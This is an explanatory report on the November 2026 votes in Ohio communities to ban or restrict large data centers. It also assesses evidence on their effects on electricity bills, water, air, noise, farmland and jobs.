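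Residents may have no vote on the rezonings for some of the largest data centers. Rezonings for "megaprojects," a category of large development defined in state law, are exempt from referendums and take effect immediately. Some data centers may qualify as megaprojects. House Bill 646, the legislature's main data center bill, would exclude data centers from tax incentives for megaprojects, according to Ellen Essman of Ohio State's farm extension service. That exclusion would be unnecessary if none could qualify now.

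### Moratoriums without a vote

A moratorium is the fastest option because a council or board of trustees can pass one without waiting for an election. Twinsburg, Ravenna, Avon and Painesville Township, all in northeastern Ohio, passed moratoriums of six months to a year, according to the Taxpayers Protection Alliance. A pause also gives residents time to collect signatures for a charter amendment.

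But the officials who pass a moratorium can also make exceptions to it. Ashville had a moratorium when EdgeConneX proposed its project. In the resolution that approved the preliminary terms, the council agreed that the moratorium did not apply to the project and suspended the moratorium as far as necessary. If the ban had been in a charter, the council would have had to ask voters first.

### How few people can force a vote

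Trenton's 128 signatures amounted to 1.6% of its registered voters because only 16% of them had voted in November 2025. Johnstown needed about 123 signatures. Under this rule, lower turnout in a town's council elections makes it easier to force a vote on its charter.

Critics can reasonably object that such a small group should not be able to force a vote on a permanent ban. A developer may already have spent years and a lot of money on a site. The city may also have to pay for a special election, and if turnout is low, a small group could decide the result too.

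A petition only puts the question on the ballot, and a majority still has to vote yes. The 820 signatures that Trenton's council wanted to require would have been very demanding. That number equaled 64% of the turnout in the last municipal election, the same kind of election that chooses the council.

The low signature requirement for charter amendments also matters more now that referendums are so difficult. If half of Trenton's registered voters took part in an election for governor, a referendum would need about 1,435 signatures within 30 days. That is 11 times as many as the charter petition needed, and Article XVIII sets no deadline for collecting signatures for a charter amendment. State lawmakers could raise the referendum requirement through a budget bill because it is in ordinary law. The charter amendment rule has been in the constitution since 1913, and lawmakers cannot change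 it without a statewide vote.

The low signature requirement is easiest to justify when the vote takes place on a general election day, as Trenton's did, because many more people vote than signed the petition. It is harder to justify when a city has to hold a special election for that question alone. Councils can sometimes avoid a special election by acting promptly on a valid petition.

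## What was on the ballot in November 2026, and how did people vote?

On November 3, 18 Ohio communities voted on 21 measures. Thirteen cities and villages voted on measures to ban or heavily restrict large data centers, according to Rogelberg. Wilmington, in southwestern Ohio, had four measures, one for each site the city had rezoned for a data center project. Perry, Ashville, Monroe Township and Sprigg Township had one each. Johnstown and Heath, where residents had also petitioned for bans, are not on the list.

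### The thirteen bans and restrictions

The results below are unofficial. The exact vote shares for Granville and Oregon come from *Eight Ohio Towns Voted to Ban Data Centers Above 25 Megawatts* (2026), a tracker from the market-news site AIStockWire. It lists eight charter bans and names Oregon's as the closest vote, so the bans in Conneaut, Defiance, Pataskala and Sunbury must each have received more than Oregon's 60.7%. Trenton's result comes from Knobel's *Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts* (2026). The results for Piqua and Upper Sandusky come from *Data centers go 0-for-21 on the ballot* (2026), an Ohio Capital Journal article in The VW Independent.

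| Place | Type of measure | Size limit | Share in favor | Project at issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conneaut | Charter ban | 25 MW | More than 60.7% | — |
| Defiance | Charter ban | 25 MW | More than 60.7% | — |
| Granville | Charter ban | 25 MW, or none (sources differ) | 82.45% | None |
| Grove City | Ban or restriction | — | Passed | Headwaters campus |
| Hubbard | Ban | None reported | Passed | — |
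| Monroeville | Ban or restriction | — | Passed | — |
| Oregon | Charter ban | 25 MW | 60.7% | Vantage data center |
| Pataskala | Charter ban | 25 MW | More than 60.7% | Aligned data center |
| Piqua | Charter ban | 25 MW, or none (sources differ) | About 67% | Meta data center |
| Sunbury | Charter ban | 25 MW | More than 60.7% | Possible Amazon data center |
| Trenton | Charter ban | 25 MW | 80% | Amazon and Prologis data centers |
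| Upper Sandusky | Charter ban | Sources differ | Nearly 77% | Gas plant and data center |
| Urbana | Ban | None reported | Passed | — |

*A dash means that these sources give no size limit or name no project.*

In at least seven of the 13 places, voters had a particular project in mind. Headwaters wants to build at least six warehouses of servers in Grove City, a suburb of Columbus (Geniusz, 2026, *From Trenton to Grove City, data centers are on Ohio ballots*). In Trenton, the Prologis facility was already under construction. The city also planned to annex 600 acres for an 18-building Amazon campus outside its limits (Nissley, 2026, *Trenton votes to ban data centers*). Pataskala's council had already turned down Aligned Data Centers, which asked a judge in September to review the decision.

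Granville was different. No one had proposed a data center there, and the organizers themselves called their measure largely symbolic, AIStockWire reported.

### Why the counts differ

The Blade counted ten communities with bans, and Gearino used the same number before the election. Other counts run from eight to 13:

- Eight places passed charter bans with a 25-megawatt limit, according to AIStockWire: Conneaut, Defiance, Granville, Oregon, Pataskala, Piqua, Sunbury and Trenton.
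- Nine passed measures modeled on Conserve Ohio's state amendment, according to The VW Independent.
- Eleven appear as bans in at least one list. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, adds Hubbard, Upper Sandusky and Urbana to the eight.
- Thirteen passed bans or heavy restrictions, according to Rogelberg, who adds Grove City and Monroeville.

Upper Sandusky's amendment is the most likely candidate for the ninth measure modeled on the state amendment. The VW Independent describes it as a ban on data centers within the city, but *Voters approve charter amendments last week that restrict data centers* (2026), from the local radio station WBNOWQCT, groups it with Oregon's and Defiance's amendments as one that restricts their size. The tenth community in The Blade's count is harder to identify. It could be Hubbard, Urbana, Grove City or Monroeville,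 depending on how a reporter distinguishes a ban from a restriction. All 13 measures passed, however they are classified.

The sources also disagree about size limits. Trapnell calls the Granville and Piqua measures outright bans, while AIStockWire lists both with the 25-megawatt threshold. WHIO's *ELECTION 2026* (2026) also reports that Piqua's vote prohibits any data center in the city. However, journalists often leave out the threshold. Nissley's headline says that Trenton voted to "ban data centers," although Trenton's measure has a 25-megawatt threshold. The word "ban" in a news report is therefore weak evidence that a measure covers data centers of every size.

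Nearly all the projects that started these disputes would be far above 25 MW, so the difference matters little for them. It matters more to a hospital or local business that might want a small server building, which an outright ban would forbid.

### How large the majorities were

Reported support for the bans ranged from 60.7% in Oregon to 82.45% in Granville, with Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Trenton in between. Final counts could change these figures slightly but could not plausibly reverse a result, because even Oregon's ban passed by more than 21 percentage points.

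Majorities were not clearly smaller in towns where a real project put jobs and tax revenue at stake. Support was highest in Granville, where voters had no investment to lose, and lowest in Oregon, where Vantage had a plan on the table. But Trenton and Upper Sandusky also had projects to consider, and support there was close to Granville's.

Conserve Ohio's conclusion that communities "overwhelmingly say no" when they have a say is true of the places that voted, but those places were not a random sample of Ohio. In many of them, residents had already organized against data centers and collected signatures to get a vote. A town with little opposition would probably never have had a measure on the ballot. Polls are better evidence about the rest of the state. In an October survey by Bowling Green State University, cited by Trapnell, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction.

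### Piqua removes three commissioners

Piqua's voters went further than those of any other community. They banned data centers by two to one and recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor and vice mayor, for approving a Meta project in late 2025.

The dispute over the project and the city's nondisclosure agreement had been growing for months, and opponents were still protesting in October, according to WHIO's *Protesters voice opposition to Meta data center in Piqua* (2026).

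The Miami County elections board called a special election for November 3, the day of the general election. Voters had to decide whether to recall each commissioner and consider possible successors, according to Mercer County Outlook's *Miami County to hold Special Election for Piqua Ballot Issues* (2026).

People who came to vote for governor or senator had to take an extra step to vote in Piqua's special election, according to *Piqua special recall election has its roots in a data center dispute* (Mobley, 2026). A photograph in *Piqua voters reject data centers, recall city commissioners* (Ali, 2026) shows people lined up behind a sign for special election check-in. The extra step may have discouraged people who did not care much about the dispute, which would have given the most committed voters more weight. But Ali described the result as overwhelming, and an evenly divided city would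 produce a two-to-one margin only if turnout were very lopsided.

The ban limits what companies may build in Piqua. The recall punished officials for a decision they had already made, but did not by itself cancel that decision. The city had signed development and utility agreements for the Meta project before the election, and it is not clear whether the ban applies to the project.

Piqua will hold another election in February 2027, which WHIO presented as a continuation of the data center dispute. Recall efforts have also spread to other cities. By early December, residents of Union, another city in the Dayton area, were collecting signatures to recall more than one city leader over a data center, according to WHIO's *Secretary of State responds to possible recall elections over Union data center* (2026). Sidney residents had begun a recall effort before Piqua voted.

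### Upper Sandusky and the gas plant

In June 2026, Smartland Energy proposed a 150 MW natural gas plant on 46 acres in Upper Sandusky, the seat of Wyandot County in the farmland of northwestern Ohio. It planned to build the plant first and then sell the electricity directly to a data center on 100 acres next door.

Smartland stressed that it would not build, own or run the data center. It had not chosen a customer, so residents had to judge the project without knowing which company would use the power. Any customer would still need the city's approval. A customer that took the plant's full output would draw six times the 25-megawatt threshold.

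Angela Huffman, a sixth-generation farmer whose land is about ten miles from the town, read in the newspaper about the proposal for a data center worth nearly $1 billion. She leads Farm Action, a national group that campaigns against corporate concentration in food and agriculture. The group had begun paying attention to data centers about a year earlier because of their effect on farmland.

Huffman and other organizers started a petition for a charter amendment. She told the Ohio Capital Journal that people already knew and worried about data centers, so the volunteers did not have to explain the problem. The hard part was reaching enough people before the deadline. The town also had another large project, a soybean processing plant for the Louis Dreyfus Company, and Huffman said its construction was already straining local infrastructure.

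Nearly 77% of voters approved the amendment. Two days later, Smartland thanked the community on Facebook and said it respected the outcome, but it did not formally withdraw.

Huffman said she does not oppose AI or development in general, but objects that tax breaks for developers and weak local protections have favored large technology companies at Ohio's expense. She said there would have been less opposition with "more of a level playing field from the start." Her account suggests that some people who voted for a permanent ban might have accepted a data center on better terms, although the measure did not give them that choice.

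### Rezonings, township zoning and tax breaks

Wilmington's four votes were referendums on whether to keep the city's rezoning of four rural residential sites for light industry. About 80% of voters rejected the rezoning in each vote. The VW Independent describes city leaders as asking voters to rezone the land, but Rogelberg describes a vote on whether to "uphold" the rezonings, which fits a referendum better. The votes canceled the four zoning changes but, unlike the charter bans, do not prevent a developer from proposing a data center elsewhere in the city.

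Ashville's vote was also about one project. Residents had gone to the Ohio Supreme Court to get a referendum on their council's agreement with EdgeConneX. They voted to block the campus entirely, although construction had already begun.

In Adams County, where part of the statewide campaign began, voters in Monroe and Sprigg townships approved zoning restrictions on large data centers to preserve farmland. Sprigg Township includes the 1,000 acres that Amazon had been evaluating. Zoning was the strongest measure township residents could vote on.

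The measure in Perry, a village in Lake County, was the mildest of the 21. It allows data centers, but any developer that wants local tax breaks must meet noise limits and take out a bond, somewhat like an insurance policy, to back its promises of local tax revenue. More than 87% of voters approved, a higher share than any reported for the bans.

It is more accurate to say that voters chose more restriction in all 21 contests than that data centers lost every one. In Perry, a voter who wanted a data center in the village could have supported the measure to make sure the data center paid its share.

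### Turnout and money

*2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (Kasler, 2026) reports that turnout in Ohio was a record. This weakens the objection that small groups of activists decided the bans, but it also makes Conserve Ohio's statewide petition harder to complete.

Neither The VW Independent nor Trapnell reports what supporters or opponents of the measures spent. Conserve Ohio had little money of its own, but local groups ran their own campaigns. Without figures for the opponents, it is impossible to tell whether developers campaigned hard and lost or mostly stayed out of the races.

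On November 4, after the vote, a data center trade group called Infrastructure for America released a "good actor pledge." Its members, which include Compass, Digital Realty, QTS and Vantage, whose project was at issue in Oregon, promised to operate openly, invest in the communities where they build, and avoid draining local power and water supplies. The Data Center Coalition did not answer the Ohio Capital Journal's request for comment on the results.

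### Ohio's share of the national vote

Ohio had more data center measures than any other state. Trapnell counted 41 across ten states, so Ohio's 21 were just over half. The VW Independent reported that the website Data Centers on the Ballot counted 47 nationwide, which would put Ohio's share a little under half.

Illinois came next, with seven measures. Some of these were advisory questions, which don't change the law. Most of Ohio's measures had direct legal effect, so its lead was probably larger in binding votes than in total measures. One community in California and one in Florida banned data centers, and voters in Nevada refused to allow them in the Eldorado Valley. A Wisconsin community will now require voter approval for any development that costs more than $450 million.

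Both national counts include only one result in the industry's favor, in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of 940 people. (Two of the 47 contests were still undecided on November 9.) Harwood's voters rejected a proposal to add another level of review for industrial developments in general, including data centers, so the vote was not a direct endorsement of data centers.

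## Do large data centers raise electricity bills and strain water, air and farmland?

Opponents of the Ohio projects say that large data centers raise electricity bills, use too much water, pollute the air, make noise and take farmland. The claim about bills is well supported in Ohio, although much of the increase so far pays for data centers not yet built. Water use, air pollution and noise depend on a site's design and its distance from homes. The farmland claim is weak for the state as a whole, though strong for some neighborhoods.

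### How one large customer changes other people's bills

Ohio utilities such as AEP Ohio deliver electricity but do not generate it. They buy it from power plants and pass the cost on to customers, according to Axios' *How data centers impact Ohio's electricity prices* (2025). A household's bill therefore covers both the electricity and its delivery, and a new data center can change the price of both.

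A data center can lower bills because much of the cost of the wires is fixed. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on its wires and sells 10 million MWh, so customers pay $10 per MWh for the wires. A data center that draws about 230 MW around the clock would buy another 2 million MWh a year. If it pays the same rate and needs no new equipment, the $100 million is spread over 12 million MWh, and the charge falls to $8.33 per MWh.

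But if the utility has to spend another $30 million a year on lines and substations for the data center, and divides that cost among all its customers, the charge rises to $10.83. In this example, the data center lowers the charge for other customers only if it adds less than $20 million a year in costs, or pays the extra itself.

Amazon argues in a June 2026 article that data centers can lower bills, comparing the grid to a road that more people help pay for. Ohio's rules have often raised bills instead. Customers have historically shared the cost of connecting data centers to the grid, according to the Consumers' Counsel. Mike Jacobs, an analyst at the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, told Signal Ohio that utilities in the regional grid spent $4.3 billion on transmission upgrades in 2024, including $1.3 billion on 37 projects in Ohio. Utilities recover such costs over many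 years, so those projects will affect bills long after 2024.

### PJM's capacity auctions

The largest increase has come from capacity, the promise that power plants will be available when demand is highest. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for 67 million people in Ohio, 12 other states and Washington, D.C., buys capacity for the whole region through an auction:

1. Utilities forecast how much electricity their customers will need, including data centers that have asked for a connection.
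2. PJM uses the forecasts to decide how much capacity it needs, plus a reserve.
3. Power plant owners offer capacity at a price, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers first.
4. The last offer PJM needs sets the price for all of them, up to a cap.

A forecast of more data centers can raise the price of the capacity that serves homes, even if those homes use no more electricity. Capacity prices rose more than ninefold in one year, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026).

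| Delivery year (June to May) | Price per MW per day | Change | Held down by a cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/2025 | $28.92 | — | No |
| 2025/2026 | $269.92 | +833% | No |
| 2026/2027 | $329.17 | +22% | Yes |
| 2027/2028 | $333.44 | +1% | Yes |
| 2028/2029 | $325.00 | −2.5% | Yes |

Prices fell slightly in the latest auction, in July 2026, because the cap was lower. Without the cap, the auction would have cost $29.7 billion instead of $16.4 billion, Utility Dive reported. The auction still left PJM 6,831 MW short of its own reliability standard, according to PJM (2026). Forecast peak demand had risen by about 2,000 MW since the previous auction, while new plants and upgrades to old ones added only 525 MW. The shortfall leaves PJM with thinner reserves but does not make blackouts certain.

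PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates how much data centers add to the cost of each capacity auction by comparing that cost with what it would have been without data centers in the forecast. In July the monitor's president, Joseph Bowring, put the data center share at $6.3 billion, or 38% of the total, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). Over the last four auctions, the share was $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion, or 46%.

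Most of this money is for future data centers. In the previous auction, forecasts of data centers that did not yet exist raised capacity prices by 61%, while existing and committed ones added 4%, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026). The association's *Inflated Ohio Utility Load Forecasts* (2026) attributes $21.3 billion in costs over three years to unbuilt data centers. *Watchdog*, published a month earlier, put the figure at more than $47 billion, but that is roughly the total cost of the three auctions.

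The research firm SemiAnalysis argues in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) that errors in PJM's model of the grid cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027, and that the design of PJM's auction is the main reason for higher bills. Even if this is true, data centers could still be partly responsible, because a badly designed auction makes each additional megawatt of demand more expensive, and data centers account for most of the added demand.

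### What capacity prices add to a household bill

The average Ohio home uses about 853 kWh a month, a steady draw of 1.2 kilowatts. Suppose it draws two or three kilowatts when the whole grid is at its peak. The first and largest price jump would then cost:

($269.92 − $28.92) × 30 days ÷ 1,000 = $7.23 a month per kilowatt

That is about $14 to $22 a month for the home. A widely quoted estimate from the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, a research group that favors a move away from fossil fuels, is $16 a month. This estimate almost certainly describes the first increase. Signal Ohio connected it to the later 22% increase, but that would add only about $4 to $5 a month by the same calculation.

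Bills rose when the higher price took effect. In June 2025, AEP Ohio's average monthly bill went up by about $27, Axios reported. The price of electricity supply rose by 10% to 35% that month for many Ohio customers, according to the Consumers' Counsel.

Capacity explains about a third of the growth in PJM's total wholesale costs, which rose from $43.5 billion in 2024 to $67 billion in 2025. Capacity's share of those costs rose from 6.5% to about 16%, while energy itself accounted for 60% in 2025, according to Utility Dive. Energy prices explain more of the growth than capacity does, and they depend on fuel costs and weather as well as on demand from data centers.

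The progressive research group Innovation Ohio projects a much larger effect, with data centers costing the average family $70 more a month by 2028 (Goodnight, 2026, *Data Centers, Ohio's Electric Grid, and Your Power Bill*). The full rise in capacity prices since 2024 comes to about $18 to $27 a month for the home in this example, and the July auction set a price slightly below the previous one. Reaching $70 would require large increases in other parts of the bill, so this projection is much less certain than the $16 estimate.

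### The study Amazon paid for

Amazon relies on a December 2025 study from the consulting firm Energy and Environmental Economics, or E3. Amazon funded the study, supplied data and reviewed it before publication, although E3 says the conclusions are its own. Amazon's article calls it "an independent study," which leaves out Amazon's role.

*Tailored for Scale* (Riu, Patel and colleagues, 2025) examined Amazon data centers served by four utilities, in California, Oregon, Virginia and Mississippi. It compared what each data center paid the utility with the additional cost of serving it, and the payments covered the cost in every case. The researchers projected an average surplus of $33,500 per megawatt for 2025, or about $3.4 million for a 100 MW data center. For 2030 they projected up to $6.1 million. Utilities could use that money to reduce other customers' rates.

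The study is useful evidence that a data center can pay for its own connection, but it does not answer the main question in Ohio. It looked at each site in isolation, without modeling changes in regional supply and demand. As Power Magazine pointed out, it also left out wider costs such as regional transmission lines and new power plants. A data center could pay its local utility more than it costs to serve and still raise capacity prices for every household in PJM.

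Amazon's most impressive example, from Mississippi, is also hard to apply to Ohio. Amazon says residents' bills there will be 16% lower than they would have been without its data center. Entergy Mississippi owns power plants, and a new customer's purchases can help cover their costs. Ohio households, however, get their power from a regional market, where more demand can push up the price.

### Why other studies disagree

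National studies have found anything from falling prices to moderate increases:

- **Lower prices.** Between 2015 and 2024, retail prices fell by 3.5% for each doubling of data center capacity, according to a study described by Rogelberg (2026), in *Data centers were actually making electricity costs cheaper*. EPRI's *Have data centers raised your electric bill* (2026), from a research institute largely funded by utilities, attributes this kind of pattern to economies of scale and finds no evidence that costs shifted to households.
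- **A small increase.** Researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania studied 385 data centers and 42 utilities between 2020 and 2025. They estimated that data centers raised residential prices by $1.70 per MWh, about 4% of the total increase, and industrial prices by $5.40, about 15%. Nordqvist (2026), in *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*, summarized the results. For the average Ohio home, $1.70 per MWh is about $1.45 a month.
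- **A slightly larger increase.** An MIT working paper put the effect on US residential rates at 2.1%, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). That is about $3 a month for the same amount of electricity at the national average price.
- **A large share of grid costs.** Cornell researchers estimated that data centers paid only 38% of the $8.25 billion in grid costs tied to their growth in 2025. The remaining $5.13 billion fell largely on residents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026). Lower-income rural households bore a disproportionate share, CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* reported.

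The results conflict less than they seem to. A study that ends in 2024 misses the capacity price jump, which reached customers in June 2025. A national average also hides differences between regions. The consulting firm Charles River Associates concluded that data centers generally had not raised retail rates except in parts of PJM, the grid region that includes Ohio, according to the Dayton Daily News' *Data centers driving up regional electric costs, study finds*. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) reports that a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study found the same exception.

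The Harvard and Pennsylvania study found no clear price increase from data centers added by the major technology companies, which are behind Ohio's biggest projects. It found an increase only from data centers that rent space to other businesses. One of its authors was an Amazon Scholar until April 2026, though the researchers took no funding from the companies discussed. A comparison between utilities may also miss a cost that all of PJM's customers share, because that cost rises on both sides of the comparison.

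There is strong evidence that data centers have raised bills in Ohio, but only weak evidence that they raise bills everywhere. Ohioans who blame data centers for the whole increase overstate their effect, since the monitor attributes less than half of recent capacity costs to them, and capacity is only one part of the bill.

### Who pays if the demand never comes?

If a utility builds expensive lines for a data center that never opens, or that uses far less power than its developer requested, its other customers would have to pay for the unneeded equipment. AEP Ohio faced this risk on a large scale because developers had asked it for about 30,000 MW, nearly as much as all the power plants in Ohio can produce in summer.

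On July 9, 2025, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) approved a special tariff, a set of prices and contract terms, for data centers in AEP Ohio's territory. The vote was 5–0, according to the PUCO's minutes. The tariff covers new data centers above 25 MW and existing ones that expand by more than that. Vorys' *Public Utilities Commission of Ohio Authorizes Tariff*, a law firm's summary, lists the main terms:

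- **Minimum payment:** up to 85% of the capacity in the contract, compared with 65% before.
- **Length:** up to four years to build up to full power, followed by at least eight more years.
- **Leaving early:** a fee equal to three years of minimum charges, available only after the fifth year at full power.
- **Cancellation:** repayment of all construction costs if the developer cancels or delays the project by more than 12 months.
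- **Proof of a site:** ownership of the land or an exclusive right to it.

Under these terms, a data center that contracts for 100 MW and uses only 40 MW could have to pay for 85 MW. The rule reduces the risk that households will pay for an abandoned project, but it does not make their power cheaper.

AEP Ohio, the regulator's staff, the Consumers' Counsel and Walmart backed the settlement that the regulator adopted, according to PUCO (2025). Amazon, Google, Microsoft and several industry groups had proposed a different one. The order also required AEP Ohio to end its halt on new data center connections.

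Requests fell about 81%, from 30,000 MW to 5,600 MW, by March 2026, according to Free Press' *Ohio waved through hundreds of data centers*. This suggests that many of the original requests were speculative. Some developers may also have moved to places the tariff does not cover or decided to generate their own power, so the drop does not show how much demand disappeared.

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association opposes the tariff and took it to the Ohio Supreme Court. It objects to singling out one industry and says regulators accepted AEP's figure of 30,000 MW without concrete evidence, according to the Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). It also says the tariff led AEP to inflate the demand forecast it gave PJM by at least 3,300 MW, Utility Dive reported. If so, the tariff has raised what customers pay for unused capacity, even though it protects them from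 paying for unused power lines. The association has an interest in the outcome because its energy group joined the technology companies' settlement. But Consumers' Counsel Maureen Willis, whose office supported the tariff, has also called for independent review of utility forecasts.

The Buckeye Institute, a free-market research group in Columbus, argues in *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) that expensive grid service pushes data centers to build their own power plants, leaving households to pay for the grid without them. The tariff does give them a reason to do this, because a data center can reduce its contracted capacity by generating power on site. However, a data center that stays off the grid does not need new public power lines, so households lose a possible contributor but avoid some costs.

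In August 2026, regulators ordered AEP Ohio to add more protections for customers, Ford (2026) reported in *AEP Ohio Ordered to Protect Customers From Rising Energy Costs*. Later that month, AEP described $8.4 million in bill assistance from five data center companies. Shillcock (2026) reported in *Few Ohioans facing higher electric bills will benefit* that this is enough to help about 21,000 people, a very small share of the state's customers.

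None of these measures changes PJM's auction. In March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by their data centers. Bowring said the companies could not keep that promise under PJM's current rules, because data centers and households buy capacity in the same auction. He wants data centers to arrange their own power supply or buy capacity in a separate auction. *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM proposed an additional auction in August to cover its shortfall, but said the auction's success would depend on states protecting their customers from cost shifts.

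### Water

A data center's water use depends mainly on how it gets rid of heat. In evaporative cooling, water carries heat away as it evaporates, so the operator has to keep replacing it. A closed-loop system recirculates the same liquid and needs little new water once it is full, but it uses more electricity if it relies on fans and chillers to release the heat. A town that insists on low water use may therefore get a data center that strains the grid more.

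Some data centers use millions of gallons of fresh water a day for cooling, according to the Consumers' Counsel. A typical American household uses about 300 gallons a day, so one million gallons a day would supply more than 3,000 homes. That would be a very large new demand for a village the size of Mt. Orab, though a particular project may use less.

A data center that draws from the Ohio River poses a different risk from one that shares a small town's wells. Demand on the hottest summer day may matter more to a local water system than the annual total. Industry representatives told Signal Ohio that recent improvements have reduced water use. To check that claim, residents need to know the cooling system, the water source and the expected maximum daily water use.

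Save Ohio Parks, a statewide environmental group, wants the state to require public reports on water use. In its 2026 report, *From Demand Drivers to Development Partners*, it also calls for data centers to use treated wastewater instead of drinking water and to capture and reuse their cooling water. Amazon promised in October 2026 to publish its energy and water use every year, starting by October 2027, according to Inside the Suits' *Amazon's data centre commitment* (2026). Company-wide totals would be less useful to a town than figures for a single site.

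### Backup generators and gas plants

Data centers keep diesel generators in case the grid fails. A planned site in Hilliard, a suburb of Columbus, includes 158 of them next to a park and an elementary school, according to Free Press's account of the Save Ohio Parks report. Diesel exhaust contains soot and nitrogen oxides, which can harm the lungs. Generators that run only for tests and short outages produce far less exhaust in a year than generators in regular use, so the number of generators alone is a poor measure of the pollution.

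Data centers could use their backup generators more as electricity supplies tighten. PJM is developing rules that would let large customers connect sooner if they reduce their demand on the grid when supplies run low. A data center could do that by pausing some of its computing or by running its generators, but running the generators would cause more local pollution. Amazon has promised that backup generators at its new sites will meet the federal Tier 4 standard, which sets much lower limits for soot and nitrogen oxides than earlier standards.

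On-site power plants are a greater concern because they can run all day. Meta plans 400 MW of gas generation in New Albany. In Ashville, EdgeConneX planned a 200 MW gas plant in December 2025 and had raised that to 800 MW by April 2026. Gearino reported that a company has also proposed building the country's largest gas power plant in Pike County, in southern Ohio, to serve a data center. Such plants typically last 25 to 30 years.

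The Hilliard project would also have gas fuel cells that could emit up to 1.45 million pounds of carbon dioxide a day. At that rate, they would release about 240,000 metric tons a year, roughly as much as 52,000 cars. Fuel cells produce electricity through a chemical reaction and do not burn gas in the ordinary sense, though Free Press' article describes gas burning while children are in class nearby. Fuel cells also emit much less soot and nitrogen oxide than diesel engines. The carbon dioxide adds to climate change but is not a direct danger to the school at those levels.

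Residents had little chance to raise these questions. According to Free Press, the state's file on the Hilliard fuel cells shows no public notice, information session or hearing. A 2025 state law gives such projects a 45-day review that requires none of them.

Save Ohio Parks blames state restrictions on renewable energy for the power shortage. It says opponents and state rules prevented more than 5,300 MW of wind and solar projects, almost as much as the 5,600 MW in AEP's queue, and that the "energy crunch would not exist" if Ohio had built them. More wind and solar power would have helped, but the two figures are not equivalent because data centers run day and night, while solar panels and wind turbines produce their full output only part of the time. PJM also sets capacity prices across a region of 13 states, including Ohio.

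### Noise

Cooling fans can run day and night, and generators add louder but less frequent noise. A trustee in Jerome Township, which has two huge Amazon data centers, told Signal Ohio that residents have complained about the noise and worry about their property values. Patrick Scanlon, the developer in Preble County, said modern facilities are quieter.

Both could be right. Sound from a single source drops by about six decibels each time the distance doubles, so a building that is barely audible half a mile away can be a serious nuisance across the street. Walls, the type of fan and the direction it faces also make a difference. Complaints from one township show that noise can be a problem, not that every large data center is loud. A town can address noise with an enforceable limit at the property line, as Perry's voters did when they made local tax breaks conditional on noise limits.

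### Farmland

Individual projects take up a lot of land. The EdgeConneX site in Ashville covers 680 acres, just over one square mile. The sites at Mt. Orab and near Manchester are larger.

Together with Amazon's planned campus outside Trenton, Scanlon's site and the Upper Sandusky project, those three sites cover about 3,700 acres. Ohio has more than 13 million acres of farmland, so the six sites would take up about 0.03% of it even if they were entirely farmland. Other projects, power plants and transmission lines need land too, but Ohio would need many times more data centers to threaten its food production.

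Losing farmland can still be serious for a township. A farmer who rents a field may lose it when the owner sells, and a campus with its own substation and gas plant is unlikely to be farmed again. In Preble County, Susan Mills Wasnack, a farmer who opposed Scanlon's project, asked why agriculture should bear the burden of a development when no one knew who would use it. Data center companies can often choose among several sites, including old industrial land, so a town can reasonably ask why a project must be built on farmland.

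## What do communities gain from data centers, and what would they give up?

A town that accepts a large data center can gain several years of construction work and a steady source of money for its government and schools, but it usually gains few permanent jobs. The amount of money depends on the agreement its officials negotiate. The biggest tax break comes from the state, so taxpayers across Ohio share the cost.

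### Construction work

Building trades unions are among the industry's strongest supporters. Matt Szollosi, who leads the Affiliated Construction Trades Ohio Foundation, told state lawmakers that he wanted to "cut through the BS that data centers in Ohio do not create jobs," CityBeat reported. He said thousands of union members worked on data centers in 2025, and that wages and apprenticeship applications were rising.

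The Cleveland Building Trades Council's *Statement of Principles on Data Centers* (2026) puts the average construction time at four to six years, long enough to train apprentices. WYSU (2025) reported that an Ohio Chamber of Commerce study put it at 18 months to three years. The difference is probably that the unions are describing whole campuses and the Chamber is describing single buildings. Some work continues after a building opens. Bryan Stewart, whose electrical design firm grew from 300 employees to more than 3,000 in 15 years, told lawmakers that his crews often return a year or two later because the technology has changed.

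In Canton, union leaders expect one project to create more than 1,000 construction jobs over four to six years, according to the Cleveland Building Trades Council's *Building trades leaders answer data center concerns*. If 1,000 jobs lasted that long, they would provide 4,000 to 6,000 years of work. A data center with 100 permanent employees would take 40 to 60 years to provide as much. Critics who count only permanent jobs therefore leave out most of the employment.

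But construction workers can travel. Crews often come from out of state, according to *Data Centers, Riches and Rebellion in Big Tech’s Inland Empire* (Jackson, 2026). If a town bans a project and the developer moves it to the next county, many of the same people could still work on it. The loss of work is larger if the project leaves Ohio.

### Permanent jobs

Data centers directly provided 24,120 jobs in Ohio in 2024, according to PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States, 2023-2024* (2026). The total was 106,000, including jobs at suppliers and jobs supported by employees' spending. NetChoice, a technology industry group, cites rounded versions of these figures to argue for data centers.

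Companies promised the state far fewer jobs. Signal Ohio reported that Amazon promised 1,058 jobs in return for its sales tax exemption, while promises for other facilities averaged about 30 jobs each. PwC's figure for direct jobs probably covers the whole data processing and hosting industry, not just the large campuses.

PwC's own numbers also show that the boom has mostly created work other than direct data center jobs. Those jobs fell by 1% between 2023 and 2024, while jobs supported by capital spending, such as construction, rose by 60%. Direct employment could still grow as unfinished buildings open.

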